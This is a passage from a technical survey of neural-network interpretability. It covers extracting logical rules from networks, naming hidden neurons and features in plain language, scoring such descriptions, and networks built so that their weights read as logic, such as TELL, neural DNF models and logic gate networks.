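Here h is a neuron in the first hidden layer and k is one in the second. The output of h is low when both inputs are 0, high when both are 1, and in between when they differ. Treating h as simply on or off would not distinguish these three cases, so the system gives it two cut-offs. The rules leave out the other four hidden neurons.

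On the XOR task with ten inputs, the best rules were 94 per cent accurate and their network 96.3 per cent. On a harder version in which three inputs matter, the rules were 83.4 per cent accurate and the network 91.9 per cent. Trieu and Son judge fidelity by comparing such accuracies, which don't show how often the rules and network give the same answer. On the harder task, they could agree on 75 to 91.5 per cent of cases, depending on how far their errors overlap.

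The rules nevertheless helped to simplify the network. Only a few of its 128 hidden neurons appeared often in them, so Trieu and Son trained a new network with ten hidden neurons, which was 92.1 per cent accurate. They expect the program to be hard to inspect by eye for larger networks, because its length grows in proportion to the network's size. They leave convolutional networks to future work.

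## Turning extracted rules into plain-language statements

A network's inputs usually have names, such as "jacket colour" or "C at position −37", but its hidden neurons don't unless someone built the network from named rules. A rule such as "Yes if h₁₇ and not h₄" can therefore describe an output neuron exactly and still mean nothing to a reader. Replacing h₁₇ and h₄ with conditions on the inputs removes the unnamed terms, but often produces a formula too long to understand. A reader needs a phrase that summarises the whole formula, or at least a name for each hidden neuron in the original rule.

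### A worked example: mirror symmetry

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network with two hidden neurons to recognise whether a row of six yes-or-no inputs is symmetric about its middle, as 101101 is. The paper prints the network's weights, so we can follow every step from the weights to a plain-language statement.

| Neuron | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
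|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| h₂ | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Both hidden neurons have small positive thresholds. The output neuron has a weight of −8.8 on each hidden neuron and a threshold of −6.4, so its rule is "yes if not h₁ and not h₂".

In h₁, the weights of mirrored inputs are equal and opposite, so its sum is

14.2(x₁ − x₆) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅)

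A pair that matches contributes nothing. If the outer pair differs, it decides the sign of the sum, because the other two pairs can contribute at most 10.8 against its 14.2. If the outer pair matches, the innermost pair decides, and if that matches too, the remaining pair does. The neuron is therefore active in three cases:

- x₁ and not x₆
- x₁ = x₆, and x₃ and not x₄
- x₁ = x₆ and x₃ = x₄, and x₅ and not x₂

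The neuron h₂ is active in the mirror images of these cases. Every pattern with a mismatched pair activates at least one of the two neurons, so the output is yes exactly when all three pairs match. This rule takes eight conjunctions of six literals each in DNF, but it can be stated in English as "the row reads the same in both directions".

This sentence is both exact and short because English has a phrase for symmetry. English has no such phrase for h₁, which is active on 28 of the 56 asymmetric patterns. "Asymmetric in one of two directions" is about the best short name for it, but doesn't specify which 28 patterns. A network's output can therefore be easy to name even when the units used to compute it are not.

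### Where the names come from

Networks built with KBANN inherit names from the original rules, provided that training leaves the meanings of the neurons stable. The remaining work is then mostly logic. One rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted for the minus-10 region of a promoter requires at least two of

- C at −12, A at −11, T at −7

and excludes any sequence with

- A or G at −12, or C, G or T at −11, or C or G at −7.

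Only three combinations satisfy both parts, so the rule amounts to "the letters at positions −12, −11 and −7 are, in that order, CAA, CAT or TAT".

When neurons have no inherited names, someone has to find out what activates each one. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a famous early case, the family-tree network. It learned facts such as "Colin has father James" about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees have the same shape. Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships has an input neuron. The people feed into six hidden neurons and the relationships into another six. After two more hidden layers, the network outputs the person who completes the fact.

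Only one person's input neuron is active at a time, so the weight from that person to a hidden neuron is the hidden neuron's entire weighted sum. The weights therefore show which people activate the neuron. Hinton compared them with the family trees and found that neuron 1 separates the English from the Italians, neuron 2 encodes a person's generation, and neuron 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of these categories appears in the training facts. Hinton also made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large.

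The named features can then appear in a rule. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of lecture slides, give this one:

if the person is in generation 3 and the relationship asks for someone one generation up, the answer is in generation 2

For Colin's father, this narrows the answer to the middle generation, and other features are needed to identify him. The sentence also leaves out that neuron 2 marks the middle generation by an intermediate output. Treating the neuron as on or off would therefore merge two generations.

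None of the six people neurons encodes a person's sex, though the task might suggest that one would, so guessing the neurons' names from the task would have led to a mistake. Hinton's explanation is that words such as "aunt" and "father" already fix the sex of the answer, which makes the sex of the first person redundant. One of the six relationship neurons encodes only the sex of the answer.

Hinton also suggested listing the people for whom the neuron is active, to avoid arguing over whether a network really understands a word like "old". With 24 people, the list is short and, apart from borderline outputs, exact. For photographs or English text, nobody can write the full list, so researchers look at a sample and name what its members have in common.

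*NEUROLOGIC* describes a more systematic approach, which first finds rules over unnamed hidden neurons and then connects each neuron to the input. For tables of data, it learns a formula that predicts when the neuron is on. For text, it masks a keyword and checks whether the neuron switches off. On four small benchmarks, its rule sets averaged between four and eleven conjunctions and reached a fidelity of 90 to 92.7 per cent. But the masking test can miss alternative keywords. If either "happy" or "glad" is enough to activate a neuron, masking one of them in a sentence that contains both leaves the neuron on.

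### Names built from known concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for names automatically, and their names were themselves logical formulas. They studied 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes, using photographs in which people had marked 1,105 concepts pixel by pixel. They counted a neuron as active on the 0.5 per cent of pixels where its output was highest. Each candidate name received the score

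(pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It combines each of these with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of three concepts scored 0.12, and one of ten scored 0.17. The longest formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so "sports fields other than football fields" describes the neuron better than "bullring".

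Across all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for ten. These values are low partly because of the cut-off. A concept that covers 5 per cent of all pixels can't score above 0.1, even if the neuron is never active outside it. Mu and Andreas nevertheless acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained.

A person still has to turn the formula into a phrase. Mu and Andreas did this for 128 neurons and judged 88 of them to have a meaningful description. The others responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection to each other, but the images did. For example, "cradle or autobus or fire escape" turned out to mean vertical rails, which were not in the list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets users add their own concepts by having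 models mark them.

The search may also miss the best formula because it keeps only the ten best candidates at each step. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to connect them, a counting formula in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives about 12 billion candidates of up to three concepts. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that a formula fitted to a neuron's highest outputs leaves out what the neuron does at lower ones. Their method fits separate formulas to several ranges of output.

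A clear name doesn't show that the network is doing something sensible. Mu and Andreas also examined a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some neurons favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. The easily named neurons in this network mostly implemented shortcuts like this one, and the better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). In the scene network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

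### Sentences written by language models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 both to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2 and to test the descriptions. GPT-4 wrote a sentence about each neuron, then used only that sentence to predict the neuron's activity on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none. OpenAI published sentences and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. In its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, the company acknowledged that the vast majority of the sentences scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its sentence after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

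Researchers now often apply the method to features rather than single neurons. They usually find the features with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The sentences are meant to be specific. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the instructions for the model that writes them include the example "The token 'er' at the end of a comparative adjective describing size."

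The 2026 methods vary this procedure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses agents that propose a description, test it and refine it in a loop. *ADAG* (2026) produces two descriptions of each neuron, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it promotes or suppresses. These can differ completely. For example, a neuron that responds to opening brackets might promote closing ones.

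Natural language autoencoders do not use separate features. One copy of a language model turns a pattern of activity into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from that text. Good reconstruction shows that the text carries enough information to identify the pattern, but the text may still not explain it, just as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection in its title.

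### Predicting activity on new inputs

Anyone can evaluate a formula mechanically, but a sentence needs a reader to decide which inputs it covers. In automated tests, that reader is usually another language model, the scorer. Three tests are common:

| Test | What the scorer does with the sentence |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature |
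| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the sentence |

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment while varying the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the sentences, and their wording. For one model, the average simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four collections of text. The scores of individual features were much less stable. On the simulation and detection tests, the ten best features from one random draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another, so the average can be repeatable even when the tests don't reliably identify the best sentences.

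An explanation's high score may not depend on its content. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2. Passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8 per cent of the time. Simulation had a similar weakness. On 400 neurons from the 2023 work, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activity. Predictions based only on the order of the passages in the file reached 0.23, because the most activating passages came first.

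The scorers may not have relied on these clues. When Chen removed the marking clue, the only stored scorer tested did about as well as before. On ordinary text without these clues, a different scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct sentences and 0.013 with sentences shuffled between features. The sentences clearly carry information, though a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score achievable without the sentence, which seems like a minimum requirement.

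Even accurate percentages can mislead when a feature is rare. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a judge model recognised, on average, at least 88 per cent of active tokens and at least 88 per cent of inactive ones. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand and the judge, using the sentence that describes it, recognises exactly 88 per cent of each kind, then among 100,000 tokens it would correctly label 88 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly label nearly 12,000 inactive ones as active.

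### Changing the neuron

A sentence describing a neuron can predict its activity perfectly and still be wrong about how it affects the output. Testing the effect requires changing the neuron's activity. In the symmetry network, the pattern 100000 activates h₁, and the output is about 0.08, which clearly classifies the pattern as asymmetric. If h₁ signals this asymmetry, switching it off should make the network classify the pattern as symmetric. With h₁ off, the output rises to 0.998, as predicted.

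Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied both kinds of test to GPT-4's sentences. To test the causal role of a neuron that supposedly represents years, one could run the model on "The year after 1990 is" and on "The year after 2010 is", then copy the neuron's value from the second run into the first. If the sentence describes the neuron's role correctly, the answer should change from 1991 to 2011. They found that even the sentences GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates on the first kind of test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second. These results cover only single neurons and sentences generated in 2023. A weak effect may also mean that many neurons contribute to the same function, in which case the sentence describes only part of the mechanism.

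Mu and Andreas tested their formulas by editing the network's inputs. They inserted words or pieces of images that should activate a chosen neuron according to its formula, and this changed the network's answers in predictable ways. That is already useful to someone who wants to know how the network can fail.

### What the wording leaves out

Exact thresholds are usually the first detail lost. "Most of the 21 conditions hold" is an exact translation of "at least 11 of 21", but people would readily use the same words for "at least 13 of 21". Their description would then be wrong whenever exactly 11 or 12 conditions hold, which happens 31 per cent of the time if each condition is independently true in half of all cases. People would also probably describe the earlier neuron with forty small weights as "A and B", leaving out the weak inputs.

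Cases outside the sample are harder to notice. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up published descriptions for 140 features that distinguish high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones. Of the 113 features that had a description, 50 had one about a topic with no evident connection to judging text. A small language model had written all the descriptions from the examples that activated each feature most strongly. The 50 descriptions may be accurate for those examples but miss what the features do when the judge reads summaries, or the features may separate the summaries for incidental reasons.

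A description can also be true but too broad. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats each description as a hypothesis and considers whether the same words would fit unrelated features equally well. For example, "responds to punctuation" might pass a prediction test for a hundred features without distinguishing them.

There is still a good case for approximate sentences. Nobody can read an exact formula with hundreds of thousands of conjunctions, but short sentences let a person search thousands of features for the few worth examining. They also suggest what to test next, as "bullring" did before the longer formula corrected it. Towell and Shavlik made a similar argument for their unclear promoter rules, which they considered vastly easier to understand than the network.

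The argument against plain-language summaries is that a fluent sentence doesn't show where it is wrong. A formula with a missing condition is wrong on definite inputs, which a program can find by comparing the formula with the network. "Common idioms conveying positive sentiment" has no definite boundary, so two readers may disagree about whether a case fits before either has looked at the neuron. This matters little to someone choosing which neuron to study, but a great deal to someone trying to establish that a network never uses a patient's postcode, because the summary drops the rare exceptions that person needs to find.

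## Networks designed so that their weights read as logic

Rule extraction works with whatever weights training produces. Some researchers instead constrain the network from the start so that anything it learns translates exactly into logical rules. The constraint also limits what the network can learn, so these designs have to be judged by the accuracy they lose as well as the rules they yield.

### Weights of −1, 0 and +1

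Suppose a neuron has yes-or-no inputs, and all its weights are −1, 0 or +1. Its sum then depends only on how many of its conditions hold, so the neuron is exactly an M-of-N rule, and the threshold determines M. Duch, Adamczak and colleagues (2000), in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describe C-MLP2LN, a method that pushes neurons into this form by adding two penalties to the training error:

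(λ₁/2) × (sum of w²) + (λ₂/2) × (sum of w²(w − 1)²(w + 1)²)

The first penalty pulls every weight towards zero. The second penalty is zero only when a weight is −1, 0 or +1. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at a weight of about 0.58, so it pushes a weight of 0.5 down to 0 and a weight of 0.7 up to 1.

Training starts with only the first penalty, at a very low strength. The method then repeatedly multiplies the strength by ten and makes the sigmoid steeper until the error jumps, which indicates that the penalty has started to remove weights the task needs. It then backs off slightly, switches to the second penalty, and continues until every weight is within 0.05 of −1, 0 or +1. Finally, it rounds the weights and makes the sigmoid so steep that it is almost a step function.

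The method trains one neuron at a time for each class, freezes it, and trains the next on the remaining data. The first neuron therefore learns the most general rule, and later ones cover rarer cases. For measurements, extra pairs of neurons learn the cut-offs that turn a number into a yes-or-no condition. On a classic set of 150 iris flowers, the result is three rules that make three errors:

- setosa if the petal is shorter than 2.55 cm
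- virginica if the petal is wider than 1.66 cm
- versicolor otherwise

On some tasks the constraint reduces accuracy little or not at all. Four rules correctly classified all 8,124 mushrooms in a standard data set as edible or poisonous, and a short rule set for thyroid disease was right in 99.36 per cent of 3,428 test cases, better than every other method tested except one decision tree.

The method failed on the records of 536 patients with four kinds of liver and bile-duct disorder. It produced 49 rules, which were right for 83.5 per cent of the training cases but only 63.2 per cent of the test cases. Giving each patient the diagnosis of the most similar known patient was right in 82.8 per cent. Duch and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between these disorders are too complex for logical rules. Like the rules for Thrun's robot arm, these rules can only divide the data into boxes.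 They point out that even a poor approximation of "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1", which one ordinary neuron computes, needs many such rules.

Removing most of a network's weights is still a common way to make it readable, and researchers have since tried it on transformers, the networks behind current language models.

### TELL: one layer, read directly

The Transparent Explainable Logic Layer, or TELL, lets weights have any size but not a negative sign. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an account by one of its designers, gives the example of a neuron with weights 5, 2 and 2 and threshold 2.5. The first input is enough by itself, and so are the other two together, which gives the rule

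x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)

*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) proves that this reading is exact for yes-or-no inputs. Its program sorts the weights and searches for the smallest sets of weights whose sum exceeds the threshold, much as SUBSET does. The layer also receives a reversed copy of each input, which allows negated conditions.

With these copies, any neuron with yes-or-no inputs can be rewritten without negative weights, so banning them doesn't restrict what a neuron can compute. The rules are readable mostly because they link inputs directly to answers, without hidden neurons in between, and because training penalises every input the layer uses, which keeps the rules short. However, a single TELL layer can't compute XOR, for the same reason that a single neuron can't. Stacking layers removes this limit but brings back unnamed intermediate conclusions.

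For numerical inputs, the layer learns a cut-off for each one. A steep sigmoid turns the measurement into a value near 0 or 1, but never exactly 0 or 1, so the proof no longer applies. An extra penalty discourages values in between. In one test, the correct answer depended on three of five random numbers:

(x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.2) OR (x₁ > 0.5 AND x₃ > 0.7)

TELL's best run recovered this rule with cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. Four competing networks, whose rules come from a truth table built after training, yielded only "x₁ > 0.5" in their best runs. But two of the four classified more accurately than TELL (99.1 and 98.4 per cent against 96.8), so they had learned more than their rules expressed.

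The largest test used photographs of 200 bird species. An existing image network compared each photograph with 768 learned image patches, and TELL replaced only the last step, which predicts the species from these similarities.

| Last step | Accuracy | Fidelity of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original image network | 84.8% | – |
| TELL | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Most accurate competitor | 84.8% | 75.6% |

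Fidelity here is an F1 score, which combines the share of the rules' positive answers that match the network's with the share of the network's positive answers that the rules reproduce. TELL's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower, but its rules were much more faithful. Its fidelity is below 100 per cent partly because the network's answer is only the species with the highest output, whereas the rules for each species are applied separately, so the rules for two similar birds can both hold. Ragno and colleagues report perfect fidelity on their four main data sets when they check each output separately.

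Even rules that matched the network perfectly would explain only its last step, because a condition such as "the similarity to patch 212 is above 0.4" still depends on a large conventional network that nobody has translated into rules. The search for rules also takes exponential time in the worst case, although it averaged about a minute here.

### Neural DNF networks and nested rules

A neural DNF network has the two layers that a formula in disjunctive normal form needs, one of ANDs and one of ORs. Its inputs are −1 for no and 1 for yes. Training chooses the weights but not the thresholds, which follow from them. For an AND neuron, the threshold is

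(sum of all weights, ignoring sign) − (largest weight, ignoring sign)

When every condition holds, the sum exceeds this threshold by exactly the largest weight. Each condition that fails lowers the sum by twice the size of its weight. If all weights are equally large, one failure switches the neuron off, so it computes a plain AND. If some weights are small, the neuron can stay on when their conditions fail.

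Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* with a neuron whose weights on five inputs, here called A to E, are −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The conditions are not-A, not-B, not-C, D and not-E, and the threshold is 18 − 6 = 12.

The usual way to turn such a neuron into a rule is to round its weights. Every weight with a magnitude above some cut-off becomes 6 or −6, and every other weight becomes 0. Here, depending on the cut-off, the rule keeps either all five conditions or only not-A and not-E.

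| Conditions that fail | Sum | Neuron active? | Rule with all five | Rule with not-A and not-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | yes | yes | yes |
| One of not-B, not-C, D | 14 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Two of these | 10 | no | no | **yes** |
| All three | 6 | no | no | **yes** |
| Not-A or not-E | at most 6 | no | no | no |

Both rounded rules give the wrong output in at least one case (in bold). The correct rule is "not A and not E, and at least two of {not B, not C, D}", which takes three conjunctions to express. Baugh and colleagues call such a neuron entangled. They penalise weights other than −6, 0 and 6 during training, but still often find entangled neurons.

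Their disentanglement method splits the neuron into several plain ANDs. It finds sets of conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight, because all the conditions in such a set can fail without switching the neuron off. It keeps only the sets that aren't part of a larger one, and creates one rule for each that leaves out the conditions in that set. In the example, half the largest weight is 3, so any one of not-B, not-C and D can be left out, but no two can. This gives the three conjunctions. The new AND neurons then replace the old one, with the same connection to the OR layer.

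The researchers compared the two translations on ten data sets using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. Rounding lowered the score by between 0.031 and 0.316, and disentanglement lowered it by between 0.003 and 0.043. The largest improvement was on the mushroom data, where the drop was 0.316 with rounding and 0.029 with disentanglement. Disentanglement did slightly worse than rounding only at predicting forest types. The rule sets were also compact. For predicting diabetes from health surveys, the program had about 28 rules, while a decision tree trained on the same data had more than 31,000 branches.

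Part of the remaining loss comes from the OR layer, whose inputs are the AND neurons' outputs and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, an OR neuron with weights 3.43 and 1.28 and threshold −1.28 receives −0.52 and 0.54 from two AND neurons. The weighted sum is −1.09, so the OR neuron becomes active. Rounding the two inputs to −1 and 1 changes the sum to −2.15, which leaves the neuron inactive. Splitting the OR neurons as well made the results worse in the researchers' experiments, so they only round them. The time needed for disentanglement also grows exponentially with the number of inputs a neuron uses, and the researchers stopped it after three minutes.

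### Łukasiewicz networks: degrees of truth

Intermediate outputs cause errors in these designs because ordinary logic has no place for them. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, treats every number from 0 to 1 as a degree of truth. It suits neurons that output their sum minus their threshold, clipped so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

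- x AND y is x + y − 1, clipped
- x OR y is x + y, clipped
- NOT x is 1 − x

These versions of AND and OR agree with ordinary logic when their inputs are 0 or 1. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, AND gives 0.3 and OR gives 1. A neuron whose weights are all 1 or −1 computes an AND exactly when its threshold is the number of plain conditions minus 1, and an OR exactly when its threshold is minus the number of negated conditions.

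Other thresholds are harder to read. Three weights of 1 with a threshold of 1 compute "at least two of three" for yes-or-no inputs, which is neither an AND nor an OR. In such cases, *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* splits the neuron into a chain of two-input neurons, tries every possible split, and keeps the one with the best fit, measured as

λ = e^(−average error)

The split "(x OR y) AND z" is wrong for one of the eight yes-or-no combinations, so its average error over these is 0.125 and λ is 0.88. A perfect match has λ = 1, and a formula that was wrong on all eight would still score 0.37. McNaughton's theorem of 1951, which the paper cites, guarantees an exact Łukasiewicz formula for every clipped neuron with whole-number weights and threshold, but that formula may have to repeat an input, which the splits never do.

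The paper compares three ways of driving weights to whole numbers:

- A fast training method for small networks is combined with a function that bends each weight towards the nearest whole number. It sometimes stops before the weights get there.
- The network calculates with weights rounded to −1, 0 or 1, while training adjusts an unrounded copy as if no rounding had taken place.
- Penalties attract weights to 0 and ±1, as in C-MLP2LN. One of them, w²(1 − w²), keeps falling beyond 1, so the program has to clip larger weights at the end.

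The last two always end with whole numbers, but the accuracy is poor. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Data set | Fast method | Rounding | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-3 (artificial figures) | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% |

On five of six data sets, all ten runs with penalties had the same accuracy, because each network gave the same answer for every case. Duch and colleagues had already classified all the mushrooms in the mushroom data set with four rules, so a short logical description exists, but these training methods failed to find it.

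Only one formula in all the experiments was exact without any splitting:

NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)

The formula classifies 97.2 per cent of the MONK-3 test cases correctly. The paper attributes the errors to mislabelled cases, but Duch and colleagues solved the same problem without errors, which suggests that the formula misses part of the true rule. Although the formula is an exact translation, nobody can apply it as printed, because body shape and jacket colour each have several possible values and the paper doesn't specify which ones it means.

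The paper also makes these networks deeper with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The neuron that adds them has two inputs with weight 1, so it is an AND if its threshold is 1 and an OR if its threshold is 0. This holds whatever the layer in between has learned, but it doesn't make that layer readable.

A heart-disease formula from one selected run shows a different difficulty. It uses five of 22 inputs and was right for 85 per cent of 61 test patients, but the reported averages imply that every run of this method scored 60 per cent, which contradicts that figure. The formula predicts heart disease unless a patient fits either of two low-risk descriptions. The first requires low blood pressure, a normal heart trace during exercise and no narrowed vessels. The second requires a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels and a chest-pain category other than "asymptomatic".

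If each description is true of a patient to degree 0.4, most readers would say that neither applies and conclude that the patient is ill. But the formula gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which counts as healthy, because two weak reasons add up in this logic. The English reading of the formula is therefore inexact, even though the formula translates the weights exactly.

### Logic gate networks

Differentiable logic gate networks, which Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace each neuron's weighted sum with a two-input logic gate. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR, two gates that each copy one input, and two gates whose output never changes. An ordinary neuron can compute all of them except XOR and its negation.

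Training in small steps can't directly make an all-or-nothing choice among 16 gates. During training, each neuron therefore calculates all 16 functions in versions that accept numbers between 0 and 1, such as ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR, and outputs their weighted average. Training adjusts the 16 weights, which always add up to 1. Afterwards, each neuron keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the network becomes a digital circuit.

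This last step can pick the wrong gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron with weight 0.4 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.3 on "A OR B".

| A | B | Trained mixture | Gate kept ("A") | Nearest gate ("A OR B") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

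The remedy is to learn the four entries of the truth table directly and round each one at 0.5, which always gives the nearest gate and needs four numbers per neuron instead of 16. This also helps with a second problem, which is that each of the 16 functions has its opposite among them, and when both have similar weights, their effects on training largely cancel. In the original version, the training signal became too small for the computer to represent accurately after 16 layers. Starting each gate as a near-copy of one input keeps the signal from shrinking so much. With both changes, deeper networks no longer lost accuracy on a task with 100 kinds of photographs, but they gained little from the extra layers.

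The main attraction of these circuits is speed, since a chip can run logic gates directly. A convolutional version from 2024 classifies a small photograph in less than 10 nanoseconds. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, made the circuits much smaller. In earlier networks the wiring between gates was random and fixed, whereas theirs learn which two signals each gate receives.

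| Circuit | Task | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned wiring, one layer | Handwritten digits | 8,000 | 98.45% |
| Fixed wiring | Handwritten digits | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Fixed wiring, convolutional | Ten kinds of photographs | almost 29 million | 85% |

A second layer of 8,000 gates raised the accuracy on digits to 98.92 per cent. Beyond three layers, further depth made no clear difference.

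Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, looked for the limits of fixed wiring. On a mixture of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing with 67 classes, a logic gate network reached 83.4 per cent, compared with 83.5 for an ordinary network. On small colour photographs, it came close to the ordinary network for up to 100 classes, but with more classes no version they tried matched the ordinary network. Doubling the number of gates per layer hardly helped.

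One likely reason is that each gate depends on so few inputs. A gate in the first layer depends on two inputs, one in the second layer on at most four, and one in the sixth on at most 64. Each photograph has 9,216 yes-or-no inputs, so each output gate depends on at most 0.7 per cent of them. A single gate would need at least 14 layers to depend on all of them, and deep networks of this kind are hard to train.

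### How much of a circuit a person can read

Small circuits can be quite readable. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained circuits with learned wiring on 20 data sets, mostly medical and commercial. They also trained circuits to imitate the output probabilities of an ordinary network, which was meant to improve the circuits' accuracy. The circuits still fell much further short of the ordinary network on some data sets than on others. They matched its 100 per cent accuracy on the mushroom data, but on letter recognition the best circuit reached 75.5 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary network.

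One of Suh and Jha's circuits detects hepatitis C with 93.6 per cent accuracy, using 22 operations and four of the 12 available measurements. It counts votes for "healthy" and "disease". One patient got eight votes for disease and seven for healthy, and Suh and Jha traced the disease votes to three conditions: the enzyme ALP was above 40.62, AST was at most 55.09 and GGT was at most 36.22. Liver disease usually raises AST and GGT, so a doctor would probably question a circuit that counts low values towards disease, and could do so only because the conditions are visible. A complete explanation would also have to cover why there were only seven votes for healthy, since an eighth would have produced a tie.

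The photograph classifier is as exact as the hepatitis circuit, because each of its almost 29 million gates is a known logical function with known inputs. A person reading one gate per second without a break would need about 11 months to read them all. Most of the signals between gates have no name, because random wiring combined them and nobody chose what they should stand for. As with unnamed hidden neurons, replacing these signals with formulas in the inputs can give a result far longer than the circuit.

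A network can be hard to understand for reasons other than its size and depth. The 8,000-gate digit network has a single layer, so every gate is a statement about at most two pixels, such as "this pixel is dark and that one is not". Each digit has 800 of these gates, and the network chooses the digit with the most active ones. Anyone can read a single statement and check it against an image, but a reader still can't tell from the 800 statements for a 3 what kind of shape the network classifies as a 3.

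## How rule sets grow with width and depth

The rule for a whole network can be too long to write down even if each neuron's rule fits on one line. The number of ways to satisfy a rule multiplies when its conditions are themselves rules, whether or not the neurons have names.

### A tree of majority votes

A network can be built entirely from majority neurons, each of which is active when at least two of its three inputs are. The first layer receives the network's inputs in separate groups of three, the second receives the first layer's outputs in the same way, and so on up to a single output neuron. With four layers, the network has 81 inputs and 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40 neurons.

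In terms of the inputs, a neuron's rule consists of minimal conjunctions, which no longer guarantee a yes if any condition is removed. A first-layer neuron that takes a majority vote of three inputs has the minimal conjunctions "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". A neuron in the next layer becomes active when any of three pairs of neurons below it is active, and each neuron in a pair can be activated in three ways, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 minimal conjunctions. In general, if each neuron in one layer has N minimal conjunctions, each neuron in the next has 3 × N². If the neurons take votes of five instead, there are ten ways to choose three active inputs, so each neuron in the next layer has 10 × N³.

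| Layers | Neurons (votes of three) | Conjunctions | Neurons (votes of five) | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 | 6 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,187 | 31 | 10 trillion |
| 4 | 40 | 14,348,907 | 156 | 10⁴⁰ |

Any DNF for these networks must list every minimal conjunction separately, as with the single neuron that takes a majority vote of 21 inputs, so none is shorter than the full list. Writing rules for "no" instead doesn't shorten it, because a majority vote is symmetric between yes and no.

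M-of-N notation shortens the rule for a single wide neuron to a form such as "at least 11 of 21", but one count of the inputs can't describe the tree. In the four-layer tree with votes of three, the output can be yes with 16 true inputs and no with 65, depending on which inputs are true.

### Parity

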